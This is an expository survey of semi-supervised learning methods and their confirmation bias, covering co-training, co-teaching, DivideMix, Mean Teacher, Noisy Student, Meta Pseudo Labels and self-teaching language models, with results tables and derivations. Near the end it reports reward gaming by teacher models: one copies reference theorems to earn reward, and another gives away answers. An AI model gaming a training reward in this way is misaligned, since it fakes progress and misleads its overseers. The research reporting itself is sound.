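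Adding more models doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of examples wrong and makes independent mistakes on another 5%. With two models, 5.8% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If ten models must all agree, the figure rises to 8.3%, because at least one model often makes an independent mistake that rules out a correct label, while the shared mistakes always pass. A majority vote among many such models would bring the error down to about 5% but no lower. Shared mistakes limit votes among several language models in the same way.

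### Natural and artificial views

Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, tested how much the views matter in text classification. When the data had a natural split into independent views, methods that used the split outperformed methods that ignored it. They also found that an artificial split may help when there is no natural one.

Artificial splits are less dependable. Du, Ling and Zhou divided the features of 30 datasets into two views and compared co-training with training on the labeled data alone (*When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*).

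| How they chose the split | Datasets where co-training was better | No clear difference | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| Using the true labels of the whole dataset | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Using only the small labeled training set | 8 | 17 | 5 |

A search for views that met both conditions worked well when it could use all the labels, but co-training is unnecessary in that case. Du and colleagues found that with only a few labels, it is hard even to check whether the conditions hold.

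They also used all the labels to check whether Blum and Mitchell's web pages met the conditions for co-training. Either view could predict the class with at least about 88% accuracy. Within a class, knowing one view improved predictions of any single feature in the other by at most about 15 percentage points. The conditions therefore held approximately, which helps explain why co-training worked there. On a language task with no natural split of the features into two views, Ng and Cardie found that self-training beat co-training and was less sensitive to its settings.

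### Deep Co-Training

Most image datasets have only one view of each example. Researchers can still train two networks on the same images from different random starting weights, so that they make somewhat different mistakes at first. But these differences can disappear. If one network labels curled-up dogs "cat" and the other trains on those labels, both will soon make the same mistake and reinforce it through the labels they give each other.

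Qiao, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition*, added a loss term to keep the networks different. They designed their method for unlabeled images, and each training step has four parts:

1. Both networks train on true labels, but on different batches of labeled images.
2. A penalty pushes their predictions on the same unlabeled images together.
3. For each network, the program makes adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make that network misclassify them.
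4. The other network trains on each changed image, using the first network's prediction for the original image as the target.

The penalty in the second part is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the two predictions.

If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, with the rest on "dog", the penalty is about 0.10. If both give "cat" 0.9, the penalty is zero, even if the photograph shows a dog. Identical networks always have zero penalty, so this term alone encourages the networks to become copies of each other. The fourth part counters this by training each network to resist changes that fool the other.

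When Qiao and colleagues left out the fourth part, accuracy on the house-number photographs in SVHN dropped suddenly after about 400 of 600 epochs, although the training losses still looked normal. At about the same time, adversarial examples made for one network began to fool the other much more often. The researchers infer that the two networks had become very similar.

With the full method, the average error of a single network was as follows.

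| Networks trained together | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.03% | 3.61% |
| 4 | 8.54% | 3.38% |
| 8 | 8.35% | 3.29% |

Tarvainen and Valpola's mean teacher had errors of 12.31% and 3.95% in the same comparison. Going from four networks to eight helped less than going from two to four. FixMatch had an even lower error on the same CIFAR-10 task, 4.31%, with a single network, but it used a different network design and heavier image alterations.

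The fourth part makes the networks respond differently to adversarial images, but the second part still trains them to agree on ordinary ones. If both networks already label curled-up dogs "cat", neither part corrects the mistake, and the fourth part uses the wrong prediction as a target.

### Co-teaching

In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) worked on a different problem, where every training example has a label but many labels are wrong, as can happen with crowdsourcing. They stress that this is not a special case of semi-supervised learning. Their method relies on networks usually fitting correct labels before memorizing wrong ones, so a low loss early in training suggests that a label is correct.

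In each batch, the program trains each network on the examples with the lowest loss under the other network. It keeps all the examples at first and gradually drops more of them over ten epochs. When 45% of the labels are wrong, it ends up keeping about 70 of every 128 examples.

The exchange matters because a network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. Once it begins to fit a wrong label, its loss on that example falls, so it is more likely to select the example again. The other network may not have fitted the same label yet, in which case its loss would still be high.

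The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. The middle column is for a version of the earlier method MentorNet in which one network chooses its own low-loss examples.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network | Co-teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, random classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, random classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, always the same wrong class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

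The advantage over one network is by far the largest in the last row, where every mislabeled example of a class has the same wrong label. On CIFAR-100, with the same kind of error, the advantage was only about 3 points.

Co-teaching also needs a good estimate of how many labels are wrong. On MNIST with 45% wrong labels of this kind, dropping 45% of the examples gave 87.6% accuracy. Dropping about 56% raised it to 97.9%, but dropping about 68% lowered it to 69.5%.

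A low loss is much less informative for pseudo-labels. A network's loss on its own hard pseudo-label is −log of its confidence, so choosing low-loss examples is the same as using a confidence threshold. If the other network calculates the loss, the test measures agreement between the two networks, which helps only if they make different mistakes.

### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, also started with noisy human labels, but they replaced the suspicious ones with pseudo-labels. After a short period of ordinary training, each epoch goes as follows:

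1. For each network, the program calculates the loss on every example and fits two bell curves to the losses, one for low values and one for high values. This is called a mixture model.
2. It calculates w, the probability that an example belongs to the low-loss curve and so has a correct label.
3. When training the other network, it keeps the labels of examples with w of at least 0.5 and treats the rest as unlabeled.
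4. It adjusts each kept label to w × given label + (1 − w) × the prediction of the network in training.
5. For the unlabeled examples, it averages the two networks' predictions to make pseudo-labels.
6. It sharpens all these labels, raising the larger probabilities and lowering the smaller ones, and trains the network on blended images, as in mixup.

Suppose an image has the label "cat", w is 0.7, and the network gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6. The adjusted label is 0.82 cat and 0.18 dog, and sharpening changes it to about 0.95 cat and 0.05 dog.

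Li and colleagues rely on different starting weights, batches, data divisions and training targets to keep the two networks' errors different. The shared pseudo-labels probably make the networks more alike. Training only on examples where the networks disagree is another way to keep them different, but these examples can include many wrong labels. Han and colleagues tested Decoupling, an earlier method of this kind, on the hardest CIFAR-10 case in their table, and its accuracy was 48.8%, no better than ordinary training. Dual Student, a later method for unlabeled images, instead limits which predictions the two networks share.

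Li and colleagues also measured what the second network adds. The table gives the best accuracy at any epoch.

| Dataset and altered labels | Ordinary training | One network, dividing its own data | One of two networks | Both, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 86.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 62.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% similar classes | 85.0% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
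| CIFAR-100, 90% random | 10.1% | 27.7% | 29.9% | 31.5% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came without a second network. Across all tests, training with a partner network made a single network only 0.2 to 2.2 points more accurate, with the largest gain on the noisiest data. Averaging the two networks' predictions at test time added a similar amount, but combining models usually helps, so this gain doesn't show that they corrected each other during training.

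Exchanging data doesn't remove confirmation bias altogether. *SemiNLL* (2020) points out that DivideMix divides the data only once per epoch, so the effects of a wrong division build up until the next one. The paper proposes dividing each batch just before training on it, using the latest version of the networks.

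## Does it help to separate the teacher from the student?

Separating the teacher from the student usually makes the pseudo-labels more accurate and limits how much one bad update affects them. But an averaged or frozen teacher has no information about the true classes that the student lacks, so mistakes they share often persist.

### From the Pi model to Mean Teacher

The Pi model, which Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, introduced, has no separate teacher. The program runs one network twice on each image, with different random shifts, noise and dropout. The loss is

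cross-entropy on true labels + w × squared difference between the two predictions.

The weight w starts at zero and rises over the first 80 of 300 epochs. When it rose too quickly, the network got stuck in a state where it didn't meaningfully classify the images. This is possible because there is no difference to penalize when a network gives every image the same prediction.

In the Pi model, each target comes from a single noisy run. Temporal Ensembling instead uses a running average, Z, of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. After each epoch, the program sets

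Z = 0.6 × old Z + 0.4 × new prediction.

Temporal Ensembling trains the network to match Z, a running average of its past predictions, corrected for starting at zero. If the network has long given "cat" a probability of 0.9 and gives it 0.2 in one epoch, the target falls only to 0.62. On SVHN with 500 labels, Temporal Ensembling had an error of 5.12%, compared with 6.65% for the Pi model. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the two were nearly equal, at 12.16% and 12.36%.

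These targets change only once per epoch, which is slow on a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola therefore averaged the network's weights instead of its predictions, and called the method Mean Teacher. After every training step,

teacher's weights = α × teacher's old weights + (1 − α) × student's new weights.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the student's weights from k steps ago a share of (1 − α)α^k in the teacher's weights. At α = 0.999, the newest weights make up 0.1% of the average, and the last 1,000 steps together make up 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The weights are 999 steps old on average, so the teacher is roughly an average over the last 1,000 steps. On SVHN, Tarvainen and Valpola used α = 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps, which averages over roughly 100 steps, because the student's older weights become outdated quickly early in training.

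Averaging filters out brief errors much better than lasting ones. Suppose a wrong label raises one of the student's weights by 1. The teacher's weight immediately rises by only 0.001, and if later batches push the student's weight back down, the teacher hardly changes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Humble Teachers Teach Better Students for Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, give this as a reason for averaging. But if many wrong labels push in the same direction, the student's weight stays high, and the teacher's weight closes 63% of the gap in 1,000 steps and 95% in 3,000.

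### How much Mean Teacher helped

Tarvainen and Valpola compared the methods on the same 13-layer network, with these average error rates over ten runs.

| Dataset and true labels | Labels only | Pi model | Mean Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77% | 9.69% | 4.35% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32% | 4.95% | 3.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43% | 27.36% | 21.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66% | 13.20% | 12.31% |

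These results are now mainly of historical interest, since FixMatch and other methods later did better. The averaged teacher helped most when labels were scarce. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, its error was less than a percentage point below the Pi model's, and without shifting and flipping the images, its error was slightly higher (17.74% against 17.08%). Switching to a larger residual network helped far more, cutting Mean Teacher's error from 12.31% to 6.28%.

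Tarvainen and Valpola also tested weight averaging without feedback from the teacher to the student. On SVHN, they averaged the Pi model's weights but didn't use the averaged model to make targets. After an initial period, the averaged model was still more accurate than the Pi model, so averaging helps even without feedback. But when labels were scarce, learning was slower and overfitting began earlier than with Mean Teacher, so the better targets seem to have helped too. These tests measured accuracy, not confidence in wrong predictions, so they are only indirect evidence of less confirmation bias.

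Tang and colleagues compared ways of updating the teacher in object detection, where a model locates and names the objects in a photograph. They used 10% of the labels in a standard dataset. Average precision (higher is better) was 23.86 with labels only, 27.26 with a fixed teacher, 28.61 when they copied the student's weights to the teacher every 10,000 steps, and 31.61 when they averaged the student's weights into the teacher's at every step. Keeping the teacher fixed protects it from the student's mistakes but also prevents it from improving as the student does.

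### Dual Student

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) object that an averaged teacher ends up as a near copy of its student. The student's weights change less and less as training progresses, and *Dual Student* proves that if they converge, a running average of them converges to the same values. On CIFAR-10, the researchers found that the distance between teacher and student shrank toward zero in both weights and predictions, while two separately trained networks stayed further apart.

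If the student labels a curled-up dog "cat" at that stage, the teacher probably does too, and the consistency loss discourages the student from correcting the mistake. In one misclassified example from Ke and colleagues, a student with an independent partner soon corrected its prediction, while a student with an averaged teacher did not.

Their remedy is to train two students from different starting weights. To keep them from becoming copies of each other, the program restricts what they exchange. Each student classifies two altered copies of an unlabeled image. Its prediction is "stable" if it picks the same class both times and at least one confidence is above a threshold, set at 0.8 for CIFAR-10. The program then applies these rules:

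- If only one student is stable, the other learns from it.
- If both are stable, the student whose two predictions are closer together teaches the other.
- If neither is stable, they exchange nothing.

The error rates below are for CIFAR-10. The Mean Teacher figures come from later work that improved on the original results.

| Method | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean Teacher | 18.78% | 11.41% |
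| Two students, always pushed to agree | 17.38% | 10.24% |
| Dual Student | 15.74% | 9.65% |

Both the second student and the stability rules seem to have helped. On SVHN with 250 labels, though, Dual Student's error was 4.24%, only slightly below Mean Teacher's 4.35%. The gain was much larger when the researchers adapted a digit classifier from one collection of handwriting to another without using labels from the second. Accuracy was 69.09% without adaptation, 80.41% with Mean Teacher and 91.50% with Dual Student. Mean Teacher also began to overfit during long training.

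A stronger partner helped more than extra partners did. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, training eight students together reduced the error only from 15.74% to 14.77%, while pairing the small network with one that had almost four times as many parameters reduced it to 12.39%. But if both students confidently label the same dog "cat", both predictions count as stable and neither corrects the other.

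### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, kept the teacher fixed during each round of training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the labeled ImageNet photographs.
2. Use it to make soft pseudo-labels for unlabeled photographs, without altering the photographs or adding noise to the teacher.
3. Train a new student, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets. Add noise by heavily altering the photographs, applying dropout and randomly skipping layers.
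4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

The unlabeled photographs came from a collection of 300 million. The researchers dropped those that a small network classified with low confidence, and they balanced the classes. This left 81 million different photographs, some of which they repeated to bring the total to 130 million.

Without noise, a student the same size as its teacher could match the teacher's soft labels. Noise makes this harder because the student has to reach the teacher's answer from a distorted photograph, with parts of its own network switched off. Xie and colleagues tested this in a single round, with a teacher and student of the same size, by removing noise only when the student trained on unlabeled photographs.

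| Training | Accuracy, 1.3 million unlabeled | Accuracy, 130 million unlabeled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without image alterations | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noisy student and noisy teacher | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Removing all the noise eliminated the entire gain with the smaller set and most of the gain with the larger one. Adding noise to the teacher also hurt performance, presumably because it made the pseudo-labels worse. The experiments in the two columns altered images differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra photographs helped.

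Larger students did better, but much of the gain came from their size. A teacher with 77.3% accuracy produced a student of the same size with 77.9% and a student one size up with 79.5%, but the larger network reached 79.2% when trained on labels alone. In two similar comparisons with bigger networks, the larger student beat the same network trained on labels alone by 0.3 and 0.7 points. These comparisons are rough because the training schedules may have differed.

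The best model came from three rounds of self-training. The first teacher was 85.0% accurate, and the three students, all of a much larger design, reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%. In the third round, the researchers also doubled the ratio of unlabeled to labeled photographs in each batch, so the last gain may not come from repeating the procedure. The same large design reached 85.5% when trained on labeled photographs alone, so the whole self-training procedure added 2.9 points.

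More rounds don't always help. One network reached 86.9% after several rounds with students of the same size. Another round with a student of that size gave no improvement, but a larger student reached 87.2%.

Xie and colleagues found in early tests that methods in which a network labels images for itself as it learns worked less well on ImageNet. They attribute this to poor predictions at the start of training, which a fixed, fully trained teacher avoids. But their first teacher was already 85% accurate, so these results are little evidence of how a teacher trained on a few hundred labels would perform.

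### What happens over longer training

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether averaged teachers stay reliable during longer training. In test-time adaptation, a trained model keeps learning from unlabeled data while in use. This is a demanding test because there are no true labels to correct the model's errors. They trained a network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then adapted it to distorted ones by training the student to match the teacher's predictions. The network went through the sequence of distortions either once or 20 times. Average accuracy was as follows.

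| Teacher | Once | 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Averaged, α = 0.999 | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |

The averaged teacher looked fine in the short test, but in the long one it did worse than no adaptation. With a different loss, its accuracy fell from 35.5% to 22.1%, while the accuracy of a student trained by a fixed teacher rose from 35.4% to 36.9%.

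The averaging formula helps explain the decline. After n steps, the teacher's original weights make up α^n of the average. With an α of 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of students that learned from earlier teachers, including their mistakes. With an α of 0.9999, this takes ten times as long. In one test, this slower average did better than a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100.

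Tang and colleagues found the opposite, with the fixed teacher doing worst. This is probably because their student, unlike Sójka and colleagues', kept training on true labels, so what it learned was more useful to pass back to the teacher.

A simple model in *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) shows how averaging can change the speed of drift without changing where it ends. It assumes that

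student's error = (1 − γ) × e₀ + γ × teacher's error,

new teacher's error = α × old teacher's error + (1 − α) × student's error,

where e₀ is the error from learning on the labeled data and γ is the influence of the pseudo-labels. If both γ and α are below 1, the teacher's error settles at e₀, whatever the value of α. At γ = 0.9, the remaining gap shrinks by 0.1% per step when α is 0.99 and by 0.01% when it is 0.999. But the equations simply mix the two errors. They leave out both the ways a student can improve on its labels and the feedback that can make errors grow, so they can't show that averaging never improves the final result.

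*Adaptive knowledge transferring with switching dual-student framework for semi-supervised medical image segmentation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the averaging more selective by moving the teacher less toward the student when the student's loss is high. This raised Mean Teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels from 82.36% to 84.08%. In the full method for medical scans, however, the loss partly measures disagreement with the teacher's own pseudo-labels, so a mistake that the student shares with the teacher can have a low loss and be averaged into the teacher.

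*Decoupled Competitive Framework for Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) also attributes the overly close tie between teacher and student to averaging. *Syn2DRE* (2026), which applies self-training to finding relationships between people, places and things in documents, recommends training a model on "signals it cannot easily infer on its own". A partner with a different design may provide such signals, but an average of the model's own past weights is unlikely to. The same concern applies to language models that learn from slowly updated copies of themselves.

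As Yamamoto and Wainwright point out, adding noise, filtering by confidence and combining models all leave the student imitating its teacher. Correcting a mistake the two share usually requires outside information, such as true labels used to give the teacher feedback on the student's performance.

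## Can a teacher learn from how well its student does?

A teacher can learn to give better pseudo-labels if the training program measures how those labels affect the student's performance on true labels. This gives the teacher outside information that a fixed or averaged teacher lacks, but only about the kinds of examples that have true labels.

*Meta Pseudo Labels*, by Pham, Dai and colleagues at Google, introduced the best-known method of this kind to counter confirmation bias. The teacher and student train at the same time. The student learns only from the teacher's pseudo-labels, and the teacher learns partly from whether the student's loss on labeled images rises or falls.

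### Two objectives

Write θ_T for the teacher's weights and θ_S for the student's. The student minimizes L_u, its average cross-entropy loss against the teacher's pseudo-labels. The student that results depends on the teacher, so call its weights θ_S*(θ_T). The teacher's objective is the loss L_l of that student on true labels:

minimize L_l(θ_S*(θ_T)) over θ_T, where θ_S*(θ_T) minimizes L_u(θ_T, θ_S) over θ_S.

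Solving this exactly would mean working out how each change to the teacher affects the student's entire training. Pham and colleagues instead look only one step ahead, replacing the fully trained student with

θ_S′ = θ_S − η × ∇L_u(θ_T, θ_S),

where η is the student's learning rate. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The teacher draws a hard label for each image in an unlabeled batch, at random according to its own probabilities.
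2. The student takes one training step on these labels.
3. The program measures how that step affected the student's loss on a labeled batch.
4. The teacher takes one step that makes the drawn labels more likely if they helped and less likely if they hurt.

### The teacher's gradient

For a single image, let P(y) be the teacher's probability for label y, and let g(y) be the gradient of the student's loss on that label. Averaged over the possible draws, the student's new weights are

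θ_S − η × Σ P(y) g(y).

Only P(y) depends on the teacher's weights. Since ∇P(y) equals P(y) ∇log P(y), a small change to the teacher moves the student's average new weights at the rate

−η × average of g(y) ∇log P(y).

Now let G be the gradient of the student's loss on the true labels, taken after its step. By the chain rule, the gradient of that loss with respect to the teacher's weights is

−η × average of (G · g(y)) ∇log P(y),

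where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The program estimates this average from the one label it drew, ŷ:

teacher's gradient = −h × ∇log P(ŷ), with h = η × G · g(ŷ).

The student's step was −η × g(ŷ), so its loss on the true labels fell by about h. The teacher moves against its gradient, so a positive h makes ŷ more likely and a negative h makes it less likely.

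Suppose an unlabeled photograph shows a curled-up dog, and the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. The student has a single weight, which applies to the feature "curled up" and starts at zero, so the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.50. The labeled batch is one photograph of another curled-up dog. Both learning rates are 1.

| | Teacher draws "cat" | Teacher draws "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
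| Student's new probability of "cat" | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Student's loss on the labeled dog | rises from 0.69 to 0.97 | falls from 0.69 to 0.47 |
| h | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| Teacher's new probability of "cat" | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The teacher moves toward "dog" whichever label it draws. But if no labeled photograph shows a curled-up animal, G is zero and the teacher gets no feedback on this mistake. If the only labeled curled-up animal is a cat, the same arithmetic raises the teacher's probability that the dog is a cat.

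Real batches contain many images, and the program calculates one h for the whole batch. If 120 of 128 pseudo-labels are right and the batch helps the student, the teacher also becomes more likely to assign the eight wrong labels. The method relies on wrong labels turning up more often in batches that help less.

Two adjustments make training more stable. The dot product ranged from about −50,000 to 50,000, so Pham and colleagues replaced it with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which has the same sign but stays between −1 and 1. They call this change crucial. The second adjustment, which helped only slightly, subtracts a running average of h, so a label has to help more than usual to become more likely. This doesn't bias the teacher's gradient, because the average of ∇log P(y) over the teacher's own draws is zero, as shown earlier for neutral self-training.

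### Results

The first test used 2,000 points in the two-crescent layout described earlier, with three labeled points in each crescent. In a typical run, a network trained on the six labels drew a poor boundary. A student trained on that network's pseudo-labels misclassified half the points, including some of the labeled ones. A teacher that received feedback from its student produced labels that separated the crescents. Pham and colleagues repeated the test only a few times and did not report an exact success rate.

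They then tested the method on photographs. Their teacher also trained on the true labels and with UDA (Unsupervised Data Augmentation), a form of consistency regularization. After the main training, they fine-tuned the student on the labeled images. The table compares the student's accuracy with that of models trained with UDA alone and with ordinary training on every label.

| Dataset and true labels | UDA | Meta Pseudo Labels | Ordinary training, every label |
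| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 94.53% | 96.11% | 94.92% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 97.11% | 98.01% | 97.41% |
| ImageNet, 10% | 68.07% | 73.89% | 76.89% |

The ImageNet figures come from single runs, and the others are averages over ten runs. FixMatch's published accuracy on the first task was 95.74%, so the advantage over the best earlier method was much smaller than the advantage over UDA.

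The largest test in "Meta Pseudo Labels" used all the ImageNet labels and Noisy Student's 130 million unlabeled images. Accuracy reached 90.2%, compared with 88.4% for Noisy Student with the same network design, and set a record at the time. Slightly larger images may have contributed to the gain. On ImageNet-ReaL, a version of the test set with corrected labels, the lead over Noisy Student was only about half a point (91.02% against 90.55%).

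### How much of this comes from feedback?

On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, adding feedback to UDA raised accuracy by 5.25 points before fine-tuning and 5.82 points after, so fine-tuning added only about 0.6. But feedback could not replace UDA. When the teacher trained only on true labels and feedback, the student was 6.05 points less accurate than a model trained with UDA alone, even after fine-tuning.

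Pham and colleagues also added feedback to teachers trained in simpler ways, on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. RandAugment trains on heavily altered images.

| Teacher's other training | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudo-labeling | 83.79% | 84.11% |
| Mixup | 84.20% | 84.81% |
| RandAugment | 85.53% | 87.55% |

The gain was smallest for the teacher trained by pseudo-labeling, where a correction would be most useful. This suggests that feedback works best when the teacher is already good and does little to improve a poor one.

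Part of the benefit remains even without unlabeled data. Another experiment used only the 4,000 labeled images, which the teacher relabeled for the student. Accuracy was 83.71%, compared with 82.14% for ordinary training on the true labels. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the same change raised accuracy from 88.17% to 91.89%. Here the method acts mainly as regularization, by making the labels harder to memorize.

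There is little direct evidence that the method reduces confirmation bias. Pham and colleagues didn't measure confidence in wrong predictions. They found that the student often disagreed with the teacher's labels during training, and they take this as a sign that the two networks hadn't converged on the same mistakes too early. But some disagreement is expected anyway, because a student can't consistently match labels drawn at random, and dropout makes agreement harder.

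I find a smaller experiment more convincing about the effect of feedback itself. It compared Noisy Student with a version of Meta Pseudo Labels that needs fewer computing resources, and the methods differed only in whether the teacher adapted to the student. With all the ImageNet labels and extra unlabeled photographs, accuracy was 85.81% with a fixed teacher and 86.87% with an adapting one. On SVHN, where the unlabeled images were high-quality, the difference was negligible (98.71% against 98.78%).

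### Costs and limits

Training has to keep both the teacher and the student in memory. The record run used 2,048 cores of Google's specialized chips for 11 days. The version that needs less memory calculates a large teacher's predictions in advance. A small network then learns from the student's feedback how to adjust them.

Looking only one step ahead also makes the teacher short-sighted. A label for an unusual image might make the student worse at first and help only after thousands more steps, but h measures just the immediate effect. The calculation also leaves out how the teacher's earlier labels shaped the student's current weights.

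The teacher may overfit a small labeled set. With 4,000 labeled images, batches of 128 and a million training steps, each labeled image supplies feedback about 32,000 times. The teacher could learn labels that improve the student's loss on those images without making it better at the task. It should help that the student doesn't train on them directly until fine-tuning, and the test results show no serious overfitting at this size. The risk is probably greater with only a few labels per class. But more labels reduce the benefit. When Pham and colleagues increased the labeled share of ImageNet from 10% to 100%, the gain from their method leveled off.

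*Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (Ng and Wang, 2022) drops the separate teacher. A single network labels a batch, takes a training step on those pseudo-labels, and compares its loss on true labels before and after the step. If the loss fell by more than usual, a second step trains the network further toward the pseudo-labels. Otherwise, it trains the network away from them. The second step also includes training on the true labels and unsupervised data augmentation (UDA).

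On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the single network reached 95.91% accuracy, compared with 95.87% for a reimplementation of the two-network method. The single network used 19% less memory, but each step took slightly longer. On SVHN, it scored 95.69% and the reimplementation scored 94.55%, well below the published 98.01% for the two-network method. The reimplementation was needed because the official code stopped with an error, so the comparison shows little about which method is better.

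On the crescents, their method reached 81.15% accuracy with six labels, compared with 76.55% for training on the labels alone. One weakness of using a single network is that it trains directly on the same labels used to measure its progress. Once it fits them almost perfectly, the loss on them barely changes, so the network gets little feedback even if many pseudo-labels are still wrong.

True labels can also correct the student's loss directly. Sifaou and Simeone (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems*, build on a method that computes the loss on the labeled data twice, once with predicted labels and once with true labels. The difference estimates the bias that pseudo-labels introduce, and the method subtracts it from the loss on the unlabeled data. For example, if predicted labels make the loss look 0.2 too low, the correction adds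 0.2. They combine this correction with feedback to the teacher and report better results than with either technique alone.

### Language models as teachers

A language model can write whole problems or training texts for a student instead of labeling existing examples. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) proposed a general reward for this, called learning progress, which is the student's performance after an update minus its performance before. The teacher can be trained on this difference as an ordinary reinforcement-learning reward, without calculating how its weights affect the student's.

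*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) used one model as both teacher and student. In its method, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes out its implications and is fine-tuned on them. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its answers are checked against known ones, and the model is trained to write more texts like those that led to the most improvement. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%.

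They also let a small model choose how to alter the examples in visual puzzles and which training settings to use. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. This test had only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used separate copies of a small model as teacher and student. They collected competition mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher wrote 64 easier problems with answers, and the student trained on these for ten steps before attempting some of the hard problems. The teacher never saw the hard problems, but its reward was the student's gain in accuracy on them, measured with true answers.

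A model trained directly on hard problems solved 9.6% of held-out hard problems from one dataset within 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's best problems to the training raised this by 9.3 points, while direct training with four times as many attempts per problem raised it by only 2.8. On a second dataset, adding the teacher's problems raised the solve rate by 4.2 points.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers without true answers, rewarding them for problems the student found moderately difficult. One of the three resulting teachers produced problems that taught students almost nothing. The problems also became much less varied. A measure of how many distinct concepts they covered fell from 35 for the original model to 11, while teachers rewarded for real progress stayed between 32 and 35.

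Yet an AI judge found fully correct solutions for only 32.8% of the useful problems, compared with 55% of those from teachers rewarded for difficulty. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure matters more than its answer for a model that is stuck. Another possible reason flawed problems can help, noted earlier, is that a wrong answer does no direct harm if the student never produces it. Rewarding teachers for their students' progress selects for useful training data, which may still contain many errors.

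In Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CPMöbius*, the teacher is a "Coach" that writes mathematics problems, and the student is a "Player" that trains on the majority vote among its own answers. The Coach's reward for each problem is

share of answers that match the vote × change in accuracy on a fixed test set.

Only the second factor, the change in accuracy, uses true answers, and it is the same for every problem in a batch. If accuracy rises by 2 points, a problem with 80% agreement scores 0.016 and one with 30% agreement scores 0.006, even if the 80% agreed on a wrong answer. The method therefore checks the overall effect of the votes but does not correct individual votes.

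The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model rose by 4.9 points. On benchmarks from outside the competition that supplied the test set, it rose by 5.4 points. Li and colleagues call the method "data-free", but they used 4,000 examples to prepare the Coach, and the method also uses the test set.

Scoring each batch by training a student on it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) avoids this training by using a reward much like h. In its programming experiments, a model writes coding tasks, and running the code supplies the correct answers. The reward is the cosine between two gradients of the student's loss, one on the new task and one on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. Each task gets its own score, so a useless task isn't rewarded for being in a good batch.

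Compared with rewarding difficulty, this raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. The mathematics gain is uncertain because results varied by almost 3 points between runs. A full run took 95 GPU-hours. A reconstruction of Sundaram and colleagues' method took 109 GPU-hours to complete a tenth as many outer steps and reached lower accuracy.

A teacher can also earn this kind of reward without teaching anything new. In *CompassPlay*'s theorem-proving experiments, the teacher saw the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient and learned to copy it, often changing only the names. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible problems were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains language models as tutors, found that a reward for learning can favor giving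 away answers over teaching, depending on how it measures learning. Its tutors practiced on a single frozen student model, so they may also have adapted to that model's mistakes.

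## What happens when a language model is fine-tuned on its own answers?

Fine-tuning a language model on its own answers can make it more accurate if something first selects the better ones, as a majority vote often does. Without selection, accuracy usually stays level or falls slightly, while confidence tends to rise.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of texts, such as questions with answers, and the loss is the cross-entropy on each token of the answer. If the model wrote the answer itself, each token acts as a hard pseudo-label. Later labels depend on earlier ones, so if one step of a calculation is wrong, the following steps build on it, and training makes the model more likely both to make the mistake and to continue from it.

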